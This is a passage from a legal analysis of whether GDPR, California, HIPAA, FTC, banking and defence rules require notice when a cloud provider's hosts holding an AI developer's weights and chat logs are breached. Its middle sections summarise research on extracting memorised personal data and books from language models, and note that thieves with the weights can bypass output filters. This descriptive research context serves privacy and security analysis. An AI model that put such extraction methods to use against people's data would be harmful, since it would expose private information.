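The intruders in Case B copied the conversation logs, so the provider must tell the developer without undue delay. In California, someone would first have to check whether the logs contain a name together with a diagnosis, but the GDPR requires no such check.

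The developer must then notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put its users at risk, which would be hard to argue for readable records of what they typed. Article 33(3) sets out the minimum contents of this notice:

- the nature of the breach, including where possible the categories and approximate numbers of people and records concerned
- the name and contact details of the developer's data protection officer or another contact
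- the likely consequences of the breach
- the measures the developer has taken or proposes to take, including any to limit the harm

The developer doesn't need all of this within 72 hours. HDPA's *Notification of data breaches*, guidance from the Greek regulator, says a controller should file on time even if some information is missing. Article 33(4) lets the controller supply the rest in phases.

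Under guidelines the EDPB updated in March 2023, a developer with no establishment in the EU must report a breach to the regulator of every member state where affected people live. A Californian developer with affected users in every member state could therefore have to send at least 27 notices within the same 72 hours.

If the breach is likely to put users at high risk, the developer must also tell them directly. A breach that exposes conversations about health, money or family would often meet this test. The developer need not tell users if it had made the data unintelligible to the intruders, for example by encrypting it.

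None of these notices has to mention the weights, and the provider's notice to the developer doesn't have to either. The list of required contents in Article 33(3) applies only to the controller's notice to the regulator. Article 33(2), which covers the provider's notice, does not prescribe any contents, so a one-line email about the conversation logs would seem to satisfy it.

The developer can rely on Article 28, which requires the provider to help it meet its breach notification duties with the information the provider has. The Greek regulator's list of what a notification must contain includes the cause of the breach, and any regulator will want to know what the developer is doing to contain it. The developer therefore has a good reason to ask how the intruders got in, which systems they controlled and for how long. The answers would probably show whether the intruders could have reached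 the weights. The developer would find it harder to use the GDPR to request a list of the checkpoint files the intruders copied, because no regulator needs that list to protect the users.

### Case C

The missing proof of copying in Case C matters less under the GDPR, because unauthorized access to personal data is enough to count as a breach. The provider still needs reasonable certainty that the intruders accessed personal data.

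This case falls between two examples in the EDPB's guidelines. In one, a controller loses a USB key holding unencrypted personal data. The controller must notify even though it can't tell whether anyone has read the key, because the data is certainly lost. In the other, a web hosting company finds a flaw that lets any user open any other user's account details. The company must notify the affected customers, but if there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw, a notifiable breach may not have occurred.

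Case C is more serious than the unused flaw because somebody did break in. But the developer still has all its data, so the reasoning about the lost key doesn't directly apply. The guidelines also describe a controller that detects a possible intrusion into its network, checks its systems and confirms that personal data was compromised. They treat the controller as aware of the breach once it has confirmed this, but they don't settle what happens if the checks are inconclusive.

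The provider should probably notify the developer. On a natural reading, an intruder with full control of a host has access to the unencrypted logs on it, just as a burglar inside an office has access to the papers on the desks. A provider could argue that control of a machine is not access to each file, and a court might agree. But the purpose of the processor's notice is to bring the matter to the controller, who can judge it. Traces of a search for checkpoint files weakened the case for notice in California, but they matter less here because they do not show that the intruder lacked access to the chat logs.

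The developer might then conclude that the risk to its users was low and tell no one else. As the controller, it would still have to document the breach. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* points out that this duty covers every breach, including those a controller does not have to report.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposal, a controller would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk, the same threshold as for telling individuals, and it would have 96 hours instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* adds that there would be a common EU template for these reports.

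Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have changed their position on the deadline. The Council's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the higher threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. It also asked the EDPB to publish lists of circumstances in which a breach is and is not likely to create a high risk. The Council announced its agreed negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position returns to 96 hours, according to *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish commentary from Diario Sabemos.

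The Commission also wanted a single EU-level entry point for incident reports. The Council would instead have one in each member state, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A developer that must notify authorities in all 27 member states may therefore be unable to do so through one entry point, although the Council's position includes some provisions on cross-border incidents.

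None of this is law yet. As White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council and the Parliament can start negotiating only when the Parliament has its own position. That may take some time. In December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its work because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party.

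The proposals do not change the processor's duty. The Council's May draft rewrites Article 33(1) and adds paragraphs on templates, lists and entry points, but it does not amend Article 33(2), which sets out that duty. Neither The Brussels Times nor White reports a change to Article 33(2) in the October position. If the higher threshold became law, a cloud provider would still have to tell the developer about every personal data breach, but controllers would report fewer breaches to regulators. Regulators would then have fewer chances to notice that a provider had told the developer late.

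The Commission's package also included a change to the definition of personal data that could have mattered more to cloud providers. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A provider storing encrypted logs without the key could have argued that the logs were not personal data for it, so it did not have to report their theft as a breach. If that argument had succeeded, the developer would have lost the notice that the GDPR now requires when someone steals its encrypted files. The argument already has some basis, because the EU's Court of Justice considers whether identification is realistic, but the amendment would have strengthened it. White reports that the member states have opposed this change since February 2026, and the Council's position keeps the existing definition.

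The Omnibus would not change the law in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Article 33 of the UK version puts the same duty on processors in the same words, but the controller reports to the UK's data protection regulator.

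## Whether weights and training files contain personal data

The answer in Case A changes if the developer's weights contain personal data. Copying them would then be a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the cloud provider would have to tell the developer even if the intruders took nothing else. Whether the theft of a training file is also a personal data breach depends on whether that file contains personal data.

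| File | Personal data under the GDPR? | On California's list? |
|---|---|---|
| User logs | Almost certainly | Sometimes, if a user typed their name and a listed item |
| Fine-tuning sets | Often, depending on the source | Sometimes, mainly in sets built from medical or account records |
| Scraped text | Almost certainly | Probably a little, in a large enough collection |
| Final weights | Disputed, but likely for a general-purpose model | Very unlikely, and hard to prove |
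| Checkpoints | Same as final weights | Same as final weights |
| Optimizer state | Doubtful on its own | Very unlikely |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adapts a model to a task or style.

### Scraped text and fine-tuning sets

Developers scrape text from news sites, forums, social media and personal websites, all of which mention people. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend ways to collect less personal data. A developer can exclude some websites before scraping, filter the text afterwards, or replace real data with synthetic data. But no filter is likely to remove every reference to a person from trillions of words, and the GDPR applies even if the remaining text contains information about only one identifiable person.

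California's statute may not cover the same text. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched mC4, a public collection of web text, for passages containing a person's name, email address and phone number. They found enough of these passages to study 32 languages. All of those details are personal data in the EU, but the California statute's list of covered information includes neither phone numbers nor email addresses without a password.

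A very large collection probably also contains some names with Social Security numbers or bank details, copied from leaked files. The statute would still cover this data even though it was already online, because it exempts only information lawfully made public from government records. However, the provider owes notice to the "owner or licensee" of the information, and it could argue that a developer that scraped a stranger's bank details neither owns nor licenses them.

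Fine-tuning sets vary more in how much personal data they contain. A set of programming exercises may contain none, while one built from users' conversations or a hospital's records contains a lot. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg data protection authority advises organisations to keep personal data in fine-tuning sets to a minimum and to prefer synthetic examples. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records counts as personal data unless the holder treats the parts separately. If a developer adds the records of ten real patients to a million invented ones and stores them together, the provider must report the theft of the whole set.

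### User logs and *EDPS v SRB*

Logs linked to user accounts are personal data for the developer. The developer might pseudonymise the logs before storing them, by replacing the account names with random codes and keeping the table that matches codes to users on its own premises. The provider might then argue that it cannot identify anyone, so the logs are not personal data for the provider and it has no breach to report.

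The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related argument in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It pseudonymised some of the comments and passed them to the accounting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

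The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that this applies only if Deloitte cannot undo the pseudonymisation. But the Court also held that the agency should have told people about Deloitte whether or not the data was personal for Deloitte, because that duty arose when the agency collected the comments. Whose perspective counts therefore depends on the duty in question.

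The Court did not say whose viewpoint counts for a processor's duty to report breaches. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB applies the controller's viewpoint to any company that handles data on the controller's behalf. If the logs are personal data for the developer, they are therefore personal data for the provider too. The draft lists the duty to report breaches, in Article 33(2), among the duties that follow. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Its approach seems right for breaches, since the developer holds the table and only the developer can judge how much harm the theft might do.

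The answer is not settled, though. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until October 30, 2026, and even final guidelines would not bind a court. EU governments are also still working on the rules, and White reports that their October negotiating position adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

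In the same judgment, the Court held that opinions are necessarily linked to the person who expresses them, so nobody has to examine their content, purpose or effect to show the link. This makes it harder to argue that chat logs are not about anyone. When a user tells a chatbot what they think of their employer, for example, those opinions are data relating to the user.

### How models memorize text

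Whether weights contain personal data is harder to determine because nobody can open the file and read a name in it. Training adjusts a language model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token in a text. For most text, these adjustments capture general patterns of language. But if a passage recurs often in the training data, the adjusted weights can make the model likely to complete it word for word when someone enters the opening words. Researchers call this "memorization" and use "extraction" for recovering the text.

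Carlini and colleagues, who did early work on extraction, proposed a definition of memorization that later researchers have kept. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a string as "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. The result is more worrying when k is low, as when a model can recite a phone number from a single web page (k = 1) rather than a software licence from a million pages.

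### Experiments on personal data

Two studies from 2026 tested whether attackers can recover personal data from language models. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) used models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They searched the models' answers for email addresses and ten-digit phone numbers, and counted only those that appeared in the Enron data, because a model can invent plausible ones. Extraction increased with model size and with how often an item was repeated in the training data.

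Luo and colleagues were more sceptical. They tested the mGPT family of multilingual models, the largest of which has 13 billion weights. They entered the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data and checked whether the model continued with the right one. The largest model correctly reproduced 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers.

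They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away, by dividing the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer by the answer's length. This share averaged 0.90 when the model got an email address right and 0.50 when it got one wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt containing a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages. They also asked for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers, 20,000 times for each language and type of data, and got very few real ones.

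The two sets of results are compatible. The same address can recur in many of a company's emails, while an address on an ordinary web page may appear only once or twice. If repetition makes extraction easier, a person who appears on a single page is at less risk than one whose address appears in thousands of emails.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about the developer's trillion-weight model. Larger models memorize more, but developers can remove duplicates and filter out personal details before training. The best evidence on recent models comes from books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. The amount memorized varied widely, but the 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorized most of several books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026)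 describes tests of four commercial models. The researchers extracted two entire books, including George Orwell's *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They call their results a loose lower bound because they ran the procedure only once in most experiments.

These results show that weights can hold long texts almost exactly. But famous books appear all over the internet, so the results do not establish that a model has memorized an obscure person's phone number.

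Tests that check only for exact copies may also miss some memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that one model had no measurable chance of producing exactly, but an 86 percent chance of producing with at most five small edits. One wrong digit makes a phone number useless to a thief, but an account of someone's illness can still identify them even if a word is wrong.

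### What a thief can do with the weights

Most of these experiments resemble what an ordinary user could try, but a thief with the weights can do more. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only query a model from those with access to its internals, and note that extraction gives stronger guarantees with internal access. The thief can calculate the probability of any continuation and try as many prompts as their computing budget allows. They do not have to get past the developer's output filters, and nobody limits or records their queries.

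A thief can do much the same things with checkpoints as with the final weights, and may find a copy saved before safety training easier to work with. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models expressly covers models that developers intend to train further.

Optimizer state is less useful because it does not produce text. In a large training run, each of its running statistics combines the effects of a great deal of text, so one person's contribution is probably negligible. That contribution may be larger after fine-tuning on a small set of records. There is little evidence because researchers usually test finished models. The question may rarely matter, because developers commonly save optimizer state with the weights and a thief normally takes both.

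### The Hamburg paper

The Hamburg authority's July 2024 discussion paper is the clearest statement of the view that language models store no personal data, which it supports with two arguments.

The Hamburg DPA's first argument is about what a model stores. Before training, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then records how likely these fragments are to follow one another. "Ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"), but this is a pattern in German rather than information about anyone called Mia Müller. The DPA contrasts this with information the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and exam answers, which points to a particular person. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key turns the weights back into the full training data.

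The second argument is about extraction attacks. Under the CJEU's case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by means that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. The Hamburg authority doubts that extraction attacks qualify, because they take expertise and an attacker needs the training data to check whether a result is real or invented. A 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues put the cost of an attack at 200 dollars, but the authority says this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of training text. It adds that bypassing a model's safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

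The Hamburg authority concludes that storing a language model on a server is "not relevant under data protection law". On that view, a cloud provider that stored only weights would not be a processor and would have no duty under the GDPR to report their theft.

According to Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, the Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, that a model is not itself personal data, but differed in treating an attack that re-identifies people from the model as a data breach. That would not help the developer much, because the breach would occur on the thief's own computer, perhaps months later, where neither the developer nor the provider could see it.

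### The EDPB's opinion

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such a model can fall within that definition. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Information can relate to a person even when encoded in a form only a machine can read. The Board therefore places more importance on what people can get out of the model than on how the model stores it.

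A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, from the model's answers. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. They should look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

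The EDPB's argument about tokens is stronger. A text file can be personal data because of how its letters are arranged, even though no single letter refers to anyone. If weights reliably reproduce an arrangement that describes a real person, it should not matter that the file contains probabilities. The book experiments also weaken the Hamburg authority's claim that a model always creates something new. The authority is right that nobody can recover the entire training set, but the GDPR protects each person's data separately.

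Hamburg's second argument is stronger, at least for a model that people can only query. A few successful attacks on old models do not prove that an attack on a new one is reasonably likely to work. Luo and colleagues' results support this point.

The EDPB's opinion has more influence in practice than the Hamburg discussion paper, which came out five months earlier, because the Board addressed the opinion to all national regulators and asked them to take the utmost account of it. Neither document binds a court, and *EDPS v SRB* did not concern AI models.

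Read literally, the opinion would make almost every general-purpose chatbot model personal data. Francis and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot for Tom Cruise's birthday. VISCHER (2024), a law firm's analysis, uses the question of who heads Switzerland's data protection authority, which a model can answer without being given the name. Both answers are information about an identifiable person, presumably from the training data. VISCHER concludes that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether a model holds personal data depends on how likely such prompts are in a particular use. For example, a company that uses a model only to sort invoices might never enter such a prompt.

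The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation leave developers some room to disagree. Under the draft, an inference about a person counts against anonymity only if it relies on the data and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. One way to check is to see whether the inference works equally well from data that excludes the person's records. A model that guesses a company email address from someone's name and employer would usually pass this check, since it could do the same for someone who was not in its training data. Most of the successes that Luo and colleagues attribute to overlap would therefore probably not count against anonymity. A developer might also describe Tom Cruise's birthday as general knowledge, though the draft does not say how widely known a fact has to be.

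Under the draft, however, a technique can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker has some way to tell which result is right. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but identifies no one because they cannot tell which one it is. A thief who extracts a thousand email addresses, some real and some invented, is in a better position, because they can send a message to each address and see which ones bounce.

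### How a theft affects an anonymity claim

Many of the safeguards that keep personal data inside a model are separate from the weights, such as filters on the model's answers, limits on the number of queries and controls on who can access the file. The EDPB's 2024 opinion recognises that measures applied to outputs may do nothing to stop direct extraction. It also accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. Theft makes an employee-only model more like a public one.

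Hamburg's argument about unlawful means depends on the assumption that people obey the law. The EDPB says in its draft guidelines that evidence can rebut that assumption, and it lists cybercriminals among the people a company may have to consider. A German law against bypassing safeguards will not deter thieves who broke into a data centre to get the weights. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people, which weakens the argument about disproportionate effort.

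The draft also says that a security incident may require a new assessment of anonymity, particularly if the earlier one relied on keeping something confidential. The organisation that suffered the incident must then determine its role and whether it has to notify anyone. In Case A that organisation is arguably the provider, but only the developer has the extraction tests and the records of how it filtered the data. The provider would have to request them, which would lead the developer to ask about the reason for the request.

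A developer that relies on secrecy faces a further difficulty, because whether the weights are personal data must first be assessed from its own position. It has unfiltered access to the weights, the expertise to attack them and usually the training data to check the results. The draft cautions against relying on a lack of motive to identify people. To claim that the weights are anonymous in its own hands, the developer needs evidence that extraction fails even with full access. If that evidence is sound, the thieves cannot extract anything either, and the theft is not a personal data breach. If it is weak, the weights were probably personal data before the theft, and the provider should have treated them as such.

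### California's AB 1008

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1008, which amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The CCPA is the state's general privacy law, and it lets people ask businesses for their data or have it deleted. Under the amended definition, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

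An earlier draft of the bill referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", but the legislature dropped that phrase. Francis and colleagues argue that the final wording leaves it unclear whether a model contains personal information. The word "system" may mean a whole product, with its user interface and filters, or just the model inside it. The legislature's analysis of the bill suggested that a business could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's inputs and outputs, which would leave the weights unchanged. The analysis also mentioned fine-tuning the model or altering its parameters directly. Francis and colleagues expect the Attorney General and the state's privacy agency to settle the question.

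AB 1008 does not make the theft of weights a notifiable breach, because it amended only the CCPA's definition of personal information, and the breach statute has a separate definition. When the legislature wanted breach notices to cover genetic data, it added genetic data to the breach statute's list. Even the CCPA's provision on lawsuits over stolen data uses a short list of sensitive items instead of the act's broad definition.

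Restoring the dropped phrase about weights would not have changed this. AB 1008 concerns the format of personal information, and the breach statute already applies to "computerized data" in any format, so whether it covers stolen weights depends on their content. Someone would have to show that the weights could reveal, say, a Californian's name with their Social Security number, or at least that there was reason to believe so. Makhlouf, Luo and their colleagues looked for email addresses and phone numbers, neither of which is enough on its own. A provider that has never tested a model would have little reason to believe its weights could reveal the required data.

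### Claiming anonymity and wanting notice

Developers have an incentive to say that their weights are anonymous. If weights contain personal data, people may be able to ask the developer to delete their data from the model. Filtering the model's answers might not satisfy such a request, and Francis and colleagues say that methods for making a model forget something are still at an early stage. Selling or licensing the model would also carry the same obligations as selling a large database of personal information.

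But a developer that claims its weights are anonymous appears to give up its right under Article 33(2) to be told by the provider if they are stolen, because that article covers only breaches of personal data.

Legally, this overstates the problem, because a developer cannot waive the provider's duty by how it labels the weights. Regulators can check whether weights contain personal data. If the developer wrongly claims that they contain none, the provider still owes it notice. If the claim is right, the GDPR never entitled the developer to notice about the weights, so it loses nothing by saying so. The claim also doesn't affect the conversation logs, so in Case B the provider must still report their theft.

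In practice, a developer's claim that its weights are anonymous matters because the provider has to decide quickly, and from outside, whether the breach affected personal data. A provider with no information about the model might notify to be safe, especially since the EDPB expects developers to prove anonymity, but having read the developer's claim gives it a reasonable basis for not notifying. The contract may support that decision, since a developer that considers its weights anonymous will not have listed them there as personal data.

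The developer would also find it awkward to complain afterwards. To show that the provider broke Article 33(2), it would have to contradict its own documents and argue that its weights contained personal data. Even if the provider were fined, the developer might then have to explain why it had refused every request to delete data from the model. Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator that cannot confirm that a developer took effective steps to make its model anonymous may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

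*EDPS v SRB* suggests a way to reduce the conflict, since the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A developer could say that its weights may contain personal data for the developer itself, but that customers who only send queries through its filters cannot realistically obtain any. It could then list model weights as a type of personal data in its contract with the cloud provider. On the EDPB's reading, the provider would have to adopt the developer's viewpoint and report a theft of the weights.

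Treating the weights as personal data has a drawback for the developer, which would have to comply with the GDPR for its own copy. It would need a legal basis for keeping the weights and a way to respond to people who ask it to delete their data from the weights. After a theft, it would also have to consider notifying regulators and perhaps the people in the training data, most of whom have never been its customers. A developer that mainly wants to hear about stolen weights may find it easier to negotiate a contract term that requires notice whether or not the weights contain personal data.

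## Health, finance, defence and network security rules

Some industries have their own breach rules, and several of these apply even when no personal data is involved. Depending mainly on the rule, the trigger is the exposure of personal records, the disruption of a service, or the exposure of information that a government controls. The developer in the worked case is not a hospital, bank or defence contractor, but some of its customers may be, and selling to the military could make it a defence contractor too.

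### Patient records and HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient records in the United States. It binds "covered entities", mainly health insurers and health care providers, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient records for them. HIPAA applies when a hospital uses a model to summarise consultations, but not normally when someone describes an illness to a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate.

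eCFR's *Notification by a business associate*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, requires a business associate that discovers a breach of "unsecured protected health information" to notify the covered entity. Health information is unsecured if an intruder could read it, for instance because it wasn't encrypted. The health department's notice in the Federal Register (2009) includes companies that only store such information, so a cloud provider has this duty even if it never looks at the files.

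In the hospital example, the developer is the hospital's business associate. The cloud provider is also a business associate under HIPAA because it is the developer's subcontractor. Notice therefore passes from provider to developer to hospital, as it does under the GDPR, and the hospital tells the patients.

California's breach statute does not define "discovery", but HIPAA does. A business associate discovers a breach on the first day it knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a provider cannot postpone discovery by leaving its logs unread. The knowledge of any employee or agent counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. If one of the provider's engineers notices on Monday that intruders are copying patient records, the provider discovers the breach that day, even if its lawyers don't hear of it until Friday.

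HIPAA also requires a fuller notice than California does. The provider must identify, as far as possible, every patient whose information the intruders reached. It must also pass on any available information that the hospital needs for its letters to patients, including a brief description of what happened and the date of the breach. The developer could use those details to work out whether its weights were at risk.

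The deadline is less helpful. A business associate must give notice without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the provider and the developer are independent contractors rather than agents, each company in the chain has its own 60 days. It could therefore take up to 180 days to notify a patient, if the provider, developer and hospital each had a good reason for the delay.

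In Case A, the intruders copied only the weights, so HIPAA requires no notice unless the weights contain patient information. HIPAA lets companies use records freely once they have removed identifying details to a set standard, and a model trained only on such records should contain nothing that HIPAA protects. A model fine-tuned on full patient records might have memorised some of them. Even then, the provider would need to know how the developer trained the model, and it could not list the affected patients by looking at the weights.

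HIPAA is stricter on the provider in Case C. It presumes that unauthorised access to patient information is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. If the intruders opened the hospital's logs, a lack of proof that they copied anything therefore does not excuse the provider. The provider could still dispute, as under the GDPR, whether controlling a host counts as accessing every record on it.

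### Customer records and the FTC Safeguards Rule

The Safeguards Rule covers financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. In *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, added a reporting duty to the rule. A company must report to the FTC if someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) gives the deadline as 30 days after discovery.

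This rule requires the financial company to report a breach to the FTC, but it does not require anyone to tell the developer. The company must supervise its service providers by contract and has good reason to make them report breaches promptly, but the rule itself does not require providers to do so. In Case A, the intruders took no customer information, so there is nothing to report to the FTC either.

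The developer might still hear of the intrusion by accident. The FTC intends to publish the reports it receives, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If a mortgage broker used the same hosts and lost its customers' files, its report could alert the developer to a break-in at their shared provider. But that depends on who the provider's other customers are and how much the broker's report discloses.

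### Service disruptions and the bank rule

US banking regulators have a notification rule that applies whether or not personal data is involved. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) sets duties for banks and for the companies that serve them. The version for national banks was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Authority, purpose, and scope*.

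The rule applies to companies whose services for banks fall under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets regulators supervise work that banks hand to outside firms. Such a company must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that two conditions are met:

- It has experienced a computer-security incident.
- The incident has materially disrupted or degraded the services it provides to that bank for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to do so.

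Cloud providers can fall under this rule. One commenter on the draft asked the regulators to distinguish cloud services from software that runs on a bank's own premises. The regulators replied that the duty applies regardless of how the company delivers the service.

Case A meets the first condition because stealing secret weights harms their confidentiality. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

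Case A fails the second condition because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the model keeps serving users. The transfer uses some network capacity, but very little if the thief copies the file slowly. Ransomware, by contrast, encrypts the original files so that their owner can no longer use them.

A provider would have to tell a bank about a botched software update that took the provider's service down for five hours, because the definition of an incident includes accidents, but not about intruders who had spent a month copying the bank's fraud-detection model.

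This gap follows from the rule's purpose. The regulators' earlier guidance covered breaches of customer information, but not ransomware that locked a bank's systems without exposing sensitive customer data. The new rule covers such attacks. The theft of a model triggers neither the guidance nor the rule if the thief takes no customer data and doesn't interrupt the service. The regulators gave seven examples of incidents that a bank must report to them, including failed upgrades, ransomware and attacks that flood a website with traffic, but none that is simply a theft of data.

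The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC originally proposed a broader rule. It included incidents that caused only potential harm, and it required service providers to notify banks immediately of anything that "could" disrupt services for four hours. The agencies narrowed it after many commenters warned that it would produce too many notices. Another commenter suggested requiring immediate notice if an incident affected the security of a bank's systems and allowing more time for disruptions. That version might have covered a stolen model, but the agencies kept disruption as the only trigger.

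The provider's response to a theft could trigger the rule. If the provider shuts down its hosts for six hours to remove the intruders, the incident has arguably disrupted the service. The regulators' examples for banks include malware that forces a bank to disconnect important systems from the internet. A provider that moved its customers to clean machines without interrupting their service would avoid triggering the rule. The rule exempts scheduled maintenance that the provider announced in advance, and a provider might be tempted to describe the removal of the intruders that way.

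Even then, only banks would receive the notice. The developer in the worked case is not a bank, so the provider would owe it no notice under this rule, even for a week-long outage. The rule could still be a model for reform that would help the developer, because it gives business customers a right to notice that does not depend on their contracts.

### Defence contracts and controlled information

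The US military requires its contractors to report breaches through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. DFARS is the set of purchasing rules that the Defense Department adds to those for the whole federal government. The clause's text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects "covered defense information", which need not be about people. To qualify, information must be unclassified and must meet two further conditions:

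- It is technical information with a military or space use that is subject to controls on access or distribution, or it belongs to another category that law or government policy requires agencies to protect.
- The military supplied it for the contract and identified it as protected, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in support of the contract.

The clause does not mention model weights, but its examples of technical information include data sets, source code and executable code, so weights could plausibly qualify. Whether they are also covered defense information depends on how the developer made them and for whom.

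| Model | Are its weights covered defense information? |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model developed for the commercial market | Very unlikely, even if the military also buys it |
| Model fine-tuned for a defence contract on public text | Doubtful, unless the government restricts access to the result |
| Model trained for a defence contract on controlled data, such as submarine sonar recordings | Probably |
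| Classified model | No, because separate rules govern classified information |

The first row applies to most developers. If a developer trained its main model for the general public, it did not develop the weights to perform a defence contract, even if it earns a lot from such contracts. But it may have to protect a version adapted with controlled military data, even though that version differs only slightly from the public model.

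If the weights do qualify, the clause covers their theft even without proof that they were copied. A "cyber incident" includes a compromise of information, and a compromise includes a violation of security policy in which someone "may have" copied information to unauthorised media. Even Case C would therefore probably be reportable. The contractor has 72 hours from discovering the incident to report it.

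However, the report goes to the Defense Department, and in Case A the contractor is the developer, which does not yet know about the theft. The clause addresses this by requiring a contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider to "require and ensure" that the provider follows the same reporting rules. Read literally, those rules require the provider to report to the Defense Department too, and do not require it to tell the developer.

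A later Defense Department memo gives the developer a reason to fill this gap. According to Executive Gov (2024), the memo makes the contractor, not the cloud provider, responsible for reporting a compromise of the cloud service. JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* gives the same interpretation. A developer cannot report a theft it doesn't know about, so a careful developer would add a contract term requiring the cloud provider to notify it. The developer's 72-hour reporting period would start only when it discovered the incident, but the Defense Department could ask whether it had ensured that the provider would report.

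If the provider counts as a subcontractor handling covered information, it must report the incident to the Defense Department. It must then give the developer, as the contractor, the report number that the department automatically assigns, "as soon as practicable". The developer then knows that an incident has occurred and can start asking questions, although the number does not show what the intruders took.

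The clause also requires the provider to keep copies of the affected systems and its network monitoring data for at least 90 days after a report. In Case A, these records could show which checkpoint files were stolen. The Defense Department can demand access to them, but the clause gives the developer no such right. The department may share information about an incident with organisations that could help to diagnose or limit it, so it could warn the developer but does not have to.

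A 2026 rewrite of the purchasing rules kept these requirements. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, issued new text in July as *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). It keeps the clause and the 72-hour limit, and still omits the clause from purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. It also suspends the next phase, due to begin in November 2026, of a programme for assessing contractors' security, but this does not affect the duty to report.

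### Government cloud services and FedRAMP

Federal agencies buy cloud services certified through a programme called FedRAMP, and certified providers must report security incidents. FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* quotes the programme's older rules as covering any suspected or confirmed incident that causes "actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the cloud service". The theft of weights from a certified service would seem to fit this description, whether or not the weights contained personal data.

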